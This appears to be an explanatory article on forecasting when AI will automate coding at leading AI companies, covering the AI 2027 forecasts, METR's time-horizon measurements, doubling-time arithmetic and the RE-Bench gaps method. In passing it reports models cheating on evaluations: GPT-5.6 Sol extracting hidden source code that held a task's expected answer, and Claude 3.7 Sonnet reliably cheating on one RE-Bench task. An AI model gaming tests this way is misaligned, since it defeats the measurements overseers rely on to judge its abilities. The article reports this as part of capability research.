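# Forecasting when AI will reach superhuman coding, and how to weigh unforeseen breakthroughs

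## The milestone being forecast and the quantities used

Forecasts of superhuman coding estimate when AI could take over all the programming work of a leading AI company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The date matters mainly because much of AI research is programming, so an AI that can do the programming should bring the next generation of AI sooner, and that generation should do the same for the one after it. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research organisation that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI comes close to automating all coding at a leading company in early 2027. Within about a year it becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The project released numerical forecasts with the scenario, built a new model in December 2025 and has since moved its dates several times, both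 later and earlier.

Published forecast dates differ by years. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some arises only because the dates refer to different milestones or to different points on a probability distribution.

### Why forecasters single out coding

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says the group first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will automate the rest of AI research, and then how long it will take to get from there to AI that outperforms people generally. Lifland most wants to predict when AI research will be automated, because capabilities could improve very quickly afterwards. The group starts with coding because it is the part of research that AI is closest to doing in full. Coding also has the best measurements, because a program either passes its tests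 or fails them. Forecasters can extend trends in measures such as the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. In a July note on the productivity of AI researchers, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the simplest economic model of the link. Research output is *Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β), where *q*ₙ is the quantity of code, *q*ₒ is the quantity of everything else and β is the share of working time spent coding. If AI multiplies the quantity of code by *M* and leaves everything else unchanged, research output rises by a factor of *M*^β. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes them eight times as fast at it, they get √8, or about 2.8, times as much research done.

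METR calls it pessimistic to assume that AI gives no help outside coding. But the formula is optimistic in another way, because it lets extra code substitute for some of the other work. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, the same eightfold speed-up would cut the time per experiment to 56% of what it was, and output would be only about 1.8 times as high.

### Superhuman coder and automated coder

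The milestone in the original forecast was the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can do the coding tasks of AI research, across every researcher's area of expertise, on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so a system that makes fewer mistakes could qualify without writing or "thinking" 30 times as fast. For each research engineer it employs, the company would gain the nominal output of 900 engineers as good as its best one.

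The AI Futures Project now uses a weaker milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a more technical definition, which compares two hypothetical companies, one with human coders and no AI and the other with AI coders and no human ones. The AI coders may use 5% of their company's computing power. AI reaches the milestone when the second company gets at least as much coding done as the first. Human engineers might still be useful alongside such a system, and the definition is not a prediction that anyone will lose a job.

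A system can be an automated coder and still fall well short of being a superhuman coder. For example, suppose a company with 1,000 engineers can run 2,000 copies of a model on 5% of its computing power. Each copy handles every coding task as well as the average engineer and three times as fast. The copies could replace the whole staff with capacity to spare, so the model is an automated coder. To have a superhuman coder, the company would need to run 30,000 copies, each 30 times as fast as its *best* engineer. It can run a fifteenth of that number, at no more than a tenth of the required speed.

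The only difference the project mentions in explaining the change is the automated coder's weaker efficiency requirement. In the old forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic treated cost and speed as a separate obstacle, to be overcome after an AI could already do the work at human cost and speed. Lifland's median estimate of the time this would take was 6.9 months. An AI could do the job and accelerate research a good deal before its price fell far enough to meet the old requirement, so the newer milestone is closer to the event the forecasters care about. However, nobody will observe the newer milestone directly, because companies will go on using engineers and AI together, and outsiders will have to infer what either could do alone.

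Forecast dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable. With Lifland's parameter values, the December 2025 model predicted an automated coder in late 2030 and a superhuman coder about a year later.

### Coding skill, research taste and the units of progress

Both definitions leave out research taste, which is the skill of setting research directions, choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have taste at least as good as the median researcher's at a leading company, but they did not require it. The December 2025 model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In that model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value as the median researcher.

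The distinction between coding and research taste matters because experiments require computing power as well as labour. Once AI does all the coding, a company can prepare experiments faster than it can run them, so further improvements in coding help less and less. Better taste continues to help because the company learns more from each experiment. This is why the model has a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers in taste and could replace the research staff as well as the coders. The rival model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has no separate term for taste. Its conclusions therefore cover the time until an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher arrives, but not the time from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which superhuman taste could make much shorter.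 That period is the later part of takeoff, which runs from automated coding to AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One commenter on the December model suggested that coding and taste may be two ends of a single range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, the gap between the milestones could be smaller than a model with two separate skills implies.

The forecasts also rely on a few units.

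- **Effective compute** is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has quadrupled.
- **Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.
- The **research progress multiplier** is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress, compared with humans working without it.

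The definition of a superhuman coder implies 900 times the coding labour, but in April 2025 Lifland's median estimate of the resulting research progress multiplier was 8.5, and Nikola Jurkovic's was 5.5. Overall AI progress would speed up by less than this multiplier, because it also depends on larger training runs. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms, so if compute kept growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 8.5 would make overall progress a little less than five times as fast.

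In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to infer that AI is making overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause.

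### Reading a forecast given as a distribution

The forecasters spread probability over many dates, and the figures people quote summarize that spread. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80% interval leaves out 10% of the probability at each end.

Lifland's April 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder used the benchmark-based method, which starts from scores on a test of AI research tasks and adds time for what the test leaves out. The median was December 2028, the most likely year was 2027, and the 80% interval ran from December 2025 to some time after 2050. The most likely year comes before the median because the probability rises quickly up to 2027 and falls slowly afterward. Each later year is less likely than 2027, but the years after 2028 together hold about half the probability. People quoting this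 forecast may therefore say either "2027" or "the end of 2028", depending on whether they mean the most likely year or the median.

This shape comes largely from the distributions of the input quantities. Lifland and Jurkovic describe most of their uncertain quantities with lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be at least five times the median as it is to be at most a fifth of it. For one of their obstacles, the step from coding with automatic feedback to coding without it, Lifland gave a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. Both ends differ from the median by a factor of 7.5, but the lower end is about five months below it and the upper end is more than three years above it. A lognormal curve with these values peaks at about half a month, while its average is about 21 months. A sum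 of several such quantities has a long right tail, which means that some probability is spread thinly far into the future.

Changes in the tail of a forecast can move the median while barely changing the most likely year. When Lifland revised the benchmark-based model in May 2025, the median moved 15 months later, to March 2030, but the most likely year went only from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion for a related reason. It matched the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved later, and Lifland told AXRP that the team still agreed that 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

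Long tails also make it harder to see where forecasters disagree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) charts each author's distribution, as of August 2026, for when the automated coder will arrive. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Kokotajlo's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Their 10% dates were five months apart and their 90% dates about forty years apart, so they disagreed mostly about what happens if automation does not come soon.

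### The condition of no slowdown

All these probabilities are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Later forecasts were less clear about what they assumed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters had explicitly excluded them. The group decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how much slowdown to expect.

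An estimate of the chance that the milestone will actually arrive by some date must account for the chance of a slowdown. If the conditional forecast gives 50% by a certain year, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that year, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. The forecasters themselves hope for a slowdown. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there were no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for a pause or a much slower pace.

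Three questions remain. When will AI reach superhuman coding if the measured trends continue? How much probability should a forecaster give to breakthroughs, meaning new methods that change the rate or direction of progress and can't be predicted from trends? If superhuman coding arrives later than the trends suggest, what would the years before then look like?

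## Extending the trend in the length of tasks AI can do

The simplest way to forecast superhuman coding is to measure the length of tasks AI can do today, find how fast that length is growing, and calculate when it will be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. METR provides the measurements. Forecasters have to judge what length is required and what shape the growth curve will take, and these judgements can move the forecast by years or even decades.

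### How METR measures time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives an unusually slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result.

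Each AI model then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 100% and 0%) to the decline. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes humans time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* = 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

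Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The first is four times the second, which corresponds to β = 1. With that value, the curve gives a 20% chance of success on four-hour tasks and an 11% chance on eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

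### The measured doubling times

In its March 2025 paper, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward the doubling time was closer to 3.5 months, though that figure was based on only a few models. Five months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

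METR revised its tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more where there had been 14. The two suites give these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

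The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend became steeper because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster extending the trend since 2023 would have cut the predicted waiting time by a fifth after the revision, although the models had not improved.

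Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also add a different amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On the revised suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. The leading models therefore passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the fast growth in that period may be an effect of measuring tasks by human time, but this does not explain the growth after early 2025.

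One candidate is reinforcement learning, a form of training that has a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. It works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. That supports a faster trend for coding tasks with automatic tests, but less so for the parts of an engineer's job that can't be tested automatically.

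### When the models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could put an upper limit on its ability.

Opus 4.6 had already made one careful forecast look too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the ends of that interval are more than 15 months of progress apart.

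The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the results. METR's March note tried several reasonable alternatives, with these effects on the 12-hour figure:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks METR has kept private | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the estimated task lengths | Falls by roughly 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

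The first result looks paradoxical because crediting the model with more successes shortens its 50% horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve less steep, which moves its midpoint toward longer tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours. Forecasts that use the 80% horizon are therefore exposed to a different error from those that use the 50% horizon.

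METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and estimates that the tasks chosen often shift the result by a factor of two in either direction. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

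Adding longer tasks will not solve every problem. In a June summary of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

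METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Long horizons are hard to measure, which is one reason to look at coding uplift as well, since the length of the test tasks doesn't cap it.

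### From the trend to a date

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used the time-horizon trend to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their calculation has five steps, and they give all task lengths in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year.

1. **Present horizon.** They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes.
2. **Horizon required.** Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, in both cases at 80% reliability.
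3. **Doubling time.** They chose 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The figure is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and the faster growth since 2024.
4. **Shape of growth.** Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
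5. **Corrections.** They added time for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted time because companies have better models than the public can use.

Under Lifland's median values, the horizon must grow from a quarter of an hour to ten work-years, or 20,000 hours, which is an 80,000-fold increase. That requires about 16.3 doublings, since 2^16.3 is about 80,000. At 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 73 months, from March 2025 to April 2031.

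For the superexponential case, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Write *d* for the first doubling time and *r* for the ratio between successive ones, here 0.9. The time for *n* doublings is

*T* = *d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … + *dr*^(*n*−1)

Multiplying both sides by *r* gives the same series moved along by one term:

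*rT* = *dr* + *dr*² + … + *dr*^*n*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except *d* and *dr*^*n*, so

*T* = *d*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

With *d* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, *d*/(1 − *r*) is 45 months. After 16.3 doublings, *r*^*n* is about 0.18, so *T* is 45 × 0.82, or about 37 months. This moves the date from April 2031 to April 2028.

As *n* grows without limit, *r*^*n* shrinks to zero and *T* approaches 45 months. The curve therefore passes through every finite horizon and becomes infinite in December 2028. An infinite horizon means that the AI's success rate stays at or above 80% however long the task is, though the AI may still fail some tasks.

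The ceiling of 45 months makes the required horizon much less important:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if each doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (2.4 million hours) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

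Moving from the first row to the last adds more than five years to the exponential forecast and 13 months to the superexponential one.

The corrections for cost, speed and unreleased models are small by comparison. METR's test runs already cost perhaps 5 to 10 times less than human labour on average, and took about a fifth of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore added only 4 months for the superhuman coder's cost and speed requirements, with an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months. They then subtracted 1.2 months for unreleased models, so the two example dates move about 3 months later, to July 2031 and July 2028.

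The full simulation drew each input from its distribution thousands of times. It also accounted for AI speeding up research before the milestone, which the worked example leaves out. Lifland's median was August 2027. The May 2025 revision moved it to February 2029, and 13 of those 18 months came from better modeling of diminishing returns to research effort.

### Whether growth should be superexponential

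The main argument is that long tasks have skills in common. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people carry out a twenty-year project using general skills, such as dividing it into stages, remembering what they have done, noticing when a plan has failed and learning what the next stage requires. An AI that had mastered these skills could apply them to projects of almost any length. It should then need fewer new abilities to go from one year to a hundred thousand years than from one second to one day, although both steps multiply the horizon by roughly 100,000. Lifland and Jurkovic similarly argue that, for humans, the gap in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than the gap between one-day and two-day tasks.

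A second argument is that the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if an AI will ever be better than humans at everything. Such an AI could do any task humans can do, however long, at least as reliably as they can. Its success rate would therefore not fall to 50% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential for years, until AI is close to surpassing people at everything, and a company might already have its superhuman coder by then. The change affects the forecast only if it comes while the time horizon is between 15 minutes and the required horizon.

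The way METR times its human baselines also complicates comparisons between AI and people. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a person who works for six hours and gives up has no effect on the length of the task, while all of an AI's failures count against it. If METR scored its human testers the way it scores AI models, their 50% horizon would be only about an hour. AI Futures Project attributes this to people's reluctance to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. Still, "human level" on METR's scale is a low and finite number, while an infinite horizon requires an AI to succeed reliably even on tasks where most of the human testers failed.

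This oddity affects the level of the horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed human attempts included. This raised the horizons by 28–47%, or about two months of progress at the April 2025 rate, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The public data do not show whether it did, so this possible bias remains untested.

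There are also reasons to expect long tasks to stay hard. AI companies can train a model on a billion short problems with known answers, but not on a billion projects that take months, because each attempt costs far more and the result arrives much later. People learn to do long projects from a few examples, while AI models so far need many more. METR also raised the possibility that the faster trend it found in 2024 and early 2025 reflected a one-time boost from training models to act as agents, in which case growth would slow once researchers had used up the easy gains.

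For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted METR's data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The superexponential curve in the forecast belongs to this hyperbolic family. In the worked example, the horizon after *m* months is 15 minutes × (1 − *m*/45)^(−6.6), which becomes infinite at 45 months.

In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published the best-known criticism of that curve, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It argued that the curve had little justification, fitted the past measurements badly and largely fixed the answer in advance. For example, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the exponential forecast would move 27 months later, as one would expect for a much weaker AI, but the superexponential forecast would move by less than 4 months.

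Lifland replies, in the clarifications to his forecast with Jurkovic, that anyone who changes the starting horizon should adjust the other inputs too. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons, so someone who believed AI could manage only 15-second tasks should also give a lower probability to superexponential growth starting immediately. In his May 2025 revision, this probability starts low and rises as the horizon lengthens, which moved the median forecast later by five months.

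This deals with the extreme case. Because the bend may still lie ahead, a poor fit to past data does not refute the revised model, but past data cannot support it either. The 10% figure is still a guess, though the revision added uncertainty around it. According to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because the evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively.

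Later results have not settled the matter. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential line on a chart from *AI 2027*, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. That line was much too high, since even Opus 4.6 in February 2026 had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour on METR's standard analysis.

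However, the chart's line was far steeper than the curve in the worked example. For February 2026, the example gives 82 minutes under exponential growth and 95 minutes under superexponential growth. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is below both, but some of the alternative fits in METR's March note would put it above both. By March 2027, the exponential curve reaches 10 hours and the superexponential curve reaches 38 hours, so the data could in principle distinguish them. But an 80% horizon of 38 hours would be longer than any task in the suite METR used for Opus 4.6.

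### One parameter and two decades

The ratio between successive doubling times affects the date more than any of the corrections do. The next table changes only this ratio and keeps the other values from the worked example.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Months to a 10-year horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 22 | January 2027 |
| 10% less time | 37 | April 2028 |
| 5% less time | 51 | June 2029 |
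| The same time | 73 | April 2031 |
| 5% more time | 109 | April 2034 |
| 10% more time | 168 | Early 2039 |

Even a 5% change in time from one doubling to the next matters, because it compounds over 16 doublings. If each doubling takes as long as the last instead of 10% less time, the forecast date moves three years later. If each takes 10% more time, the date moves almost eight years later still. Uncertainty about the ratio between successive doubling times therefore stretches the late end of the forecast more than the early end, which is one reason the published distributions have long right tails.

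The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a version of the same parameter, but its horizon depends on effective compute instead of the calendar. The parameter, called the change in difficulty per doubling, is how much more or less progress in effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs than the one before. Varying it alone moves the arrival of the automated coder from about 2028 to about 2050. The spread is wider than in the table partly because the model assumes that growth in computing power slows over time, so if late doublings are harder, they also fall in years when the inputs are growing more slowly.

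### How long a horizon is enough

METR suggested one month, or 167 working hours, as a round figure for the task length at which AI would have very large economic effects. New employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have learned the context of their work, and an AI that could do a month's work might learn it too. AI reaches that task length in 2030 if METR's trend of doubling every seven months continues, and in 2027 if the faster trend since 2024 does. Jurkovic's median estimate of the task length required for a superhuman coder is only slightly higher, at 1.5 months, but his 80% interval runs from 16 hours to two years.

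Lifland's interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, but he does not think an AI coder must be able to plan centuries ahead. For real work, he estimates a median of six months, with an interval from one week to 12 years, if the best humans did the tasks with strong incentives to finish quickly. The longer figures come from converting this estimate into a horizon on an extended version of METR's test suite, timed in METR's way. The conversion multiplies the median by 20.

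A conversion is needed partly because METR's human testers, like a new hire or a freelancer, have never seen the project. An engineer who knows the code would finish sooner, so a task that METR times at one month may represent much less than a month of work inside a company. The test tasks also have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, while much real work involves other people and unwritten goals. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An AI might therefore need a horizon of years on METR's tasks before it could manage a few months of ordinary engineering.

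Nobody could measure this gap in April 2025, but some evidence has appeared since. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the METR-based figures are estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability.

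Naam takes the gap as a reason to distrust the forecasts. But Lifland's median already allowed for a factor of 20, and replacing it with 33 or 41 adds only about one doubling, or roughly four months at the April 2025 rate. For anyone who treats a month on METR's tasks as a month of real work, the gap adds about five doublings, or nearly two years at the same rate.

Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening. This would be harder to account for than a fixed gap, which forecasters can include in the required horizon once. If the gap keeps widening, horizons on real work take longer to double than horizons on the test suite. With a doubling time of nine months instead of 4.5, the 73 months in the exponential example would become 147.

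## Adding up the gaps between a benchmark and an engineer's job

Lifland's 20-fold conversion from real work to METR's test tasks puts every difference between a test and a job into one number. Lifland and Jurkovic also tried to estimate the differences one by one, using a second method called benchmarks-and-gaps. They first forecast when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, then added the time they expected AI to need to overcome each remaining obstacle to doing a company engineer's job. Lifland gave this method much more weight than the time-horizon trend because it makes the obstacles explicit.

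### RE-Bench and the score of 1.5

RE-Bench has seven tasks, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster or further training the language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each task starts with working code, and the aim is to raise its automatic score as far as possible. METR scales the results so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. Human testers scored a median of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. About a tenth of their attempts scored above 1.22.

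Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks. They allowed best-of-K, in which an AI makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, so they dropped a task that a model could do well on by luck. They dropped another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. In early 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6.

They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, provided that the AI costs no more than a human would. That score beats about 95% of the human attempts, and they thought the best human would average about 1.5 across the tasks. The highest achievable score is uncertain, but the estimates for the seven tasks average 1.67.

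To estimate the date, they fitted a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to the record scores. The ceiling is hard to estimate from scores of 0.6 and below, so they assumed one with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The fit predicted saturation in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year.

The critic titotal objected that the answer depends on the choice of ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 1.4, AI never reaches 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense because human experts had already scored 1.

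Later scores support them on that point. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the record rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the new record, on five of the seven tasks. The median prediction from 421 forecasters had been 1.1. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen had expected faster progress.

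These two scores also show how much the ceiling still matters. On a logistic curve with ceiling *C*, the quantity ln(*S*/(*C* − *S*)) rises by the same amount each year, where *S* is the score. If *C* is 2.0, this quantity rose from −0.82 to 0.26 during 2025, a gain of 1.08. At a score of 1.5 it would be 1.10. Gaining the remaining 0.84 would take about nine months, which puts saturation around October 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67, the date is February 2027. The ceiling is still a guess, but choosing another plausible value above 1.5 moves the date only by months, unless that value is very close to 1.5.

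Results on a similar benchmark suggest that the leading models are now near this point. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave AI agents up to 12 hours to improve working solutions to 100 problems from many sciences. Claude Opus 5.5 beat established expert solutions on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both passed the experts within two hours, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

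### The seven gaps

A good RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines of code in a small program, and the AI can check its score at any time. An engineer at an AI company works in a far larger codebase and often has no such score. Lifland and Jurkovic listed six such differences and added an allowance for any they had missed.

Each gap has a milestone that keeps all the earlier requirements and adds a new one. For example, an AI must be able to handle a huge codebase with tests before it can handle one without them. Each estimate therefore covers only the extra time after the previous milestone, so a forecaster can add the estimates together. If the milestones were separate skills, AI could acquire several of them at once, and the total wait might be no longer than the wait for the slowest one.

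The forecasting company FutureSearch made its own estimates. The table gives the medians in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What AI must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people weeks, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebase complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling up to 500,000 or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
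| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many copies as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
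| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The first row continues the time-horizon trend. Lifland's median inputs imply an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours when RE-Bench saturates and a required horizon of about 90 hours. Closing that gap takes five doublings, or 15 months at his assumed three months per doubling. The simulated median was 18 months.

Lifland also treated codebase size as a trend, estimating that larger codebases would require about two more doublings, or six months. He halved this because nothing else would be getting harder at the same time. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch doubted that any trend from small programs would carry over to a 20,000-line change in a codebase of half a million lines. Companies might have to create artificial examples of such changes to train on, which could take a long time.

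FutureSearch expected the price of running a model of given ability to fall more slowly than Lifland did. In December 2025 Lifland found an error in his reasoning, and his corrected calculation for the cost and speed gap gives about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between them. Much of this gap disappears if the goal is an automated coder.

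### Why the medians don't simply add

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but that isn't the median of his total, because each estimate has a long tail of high values and one very long gap is enough to make the total long.

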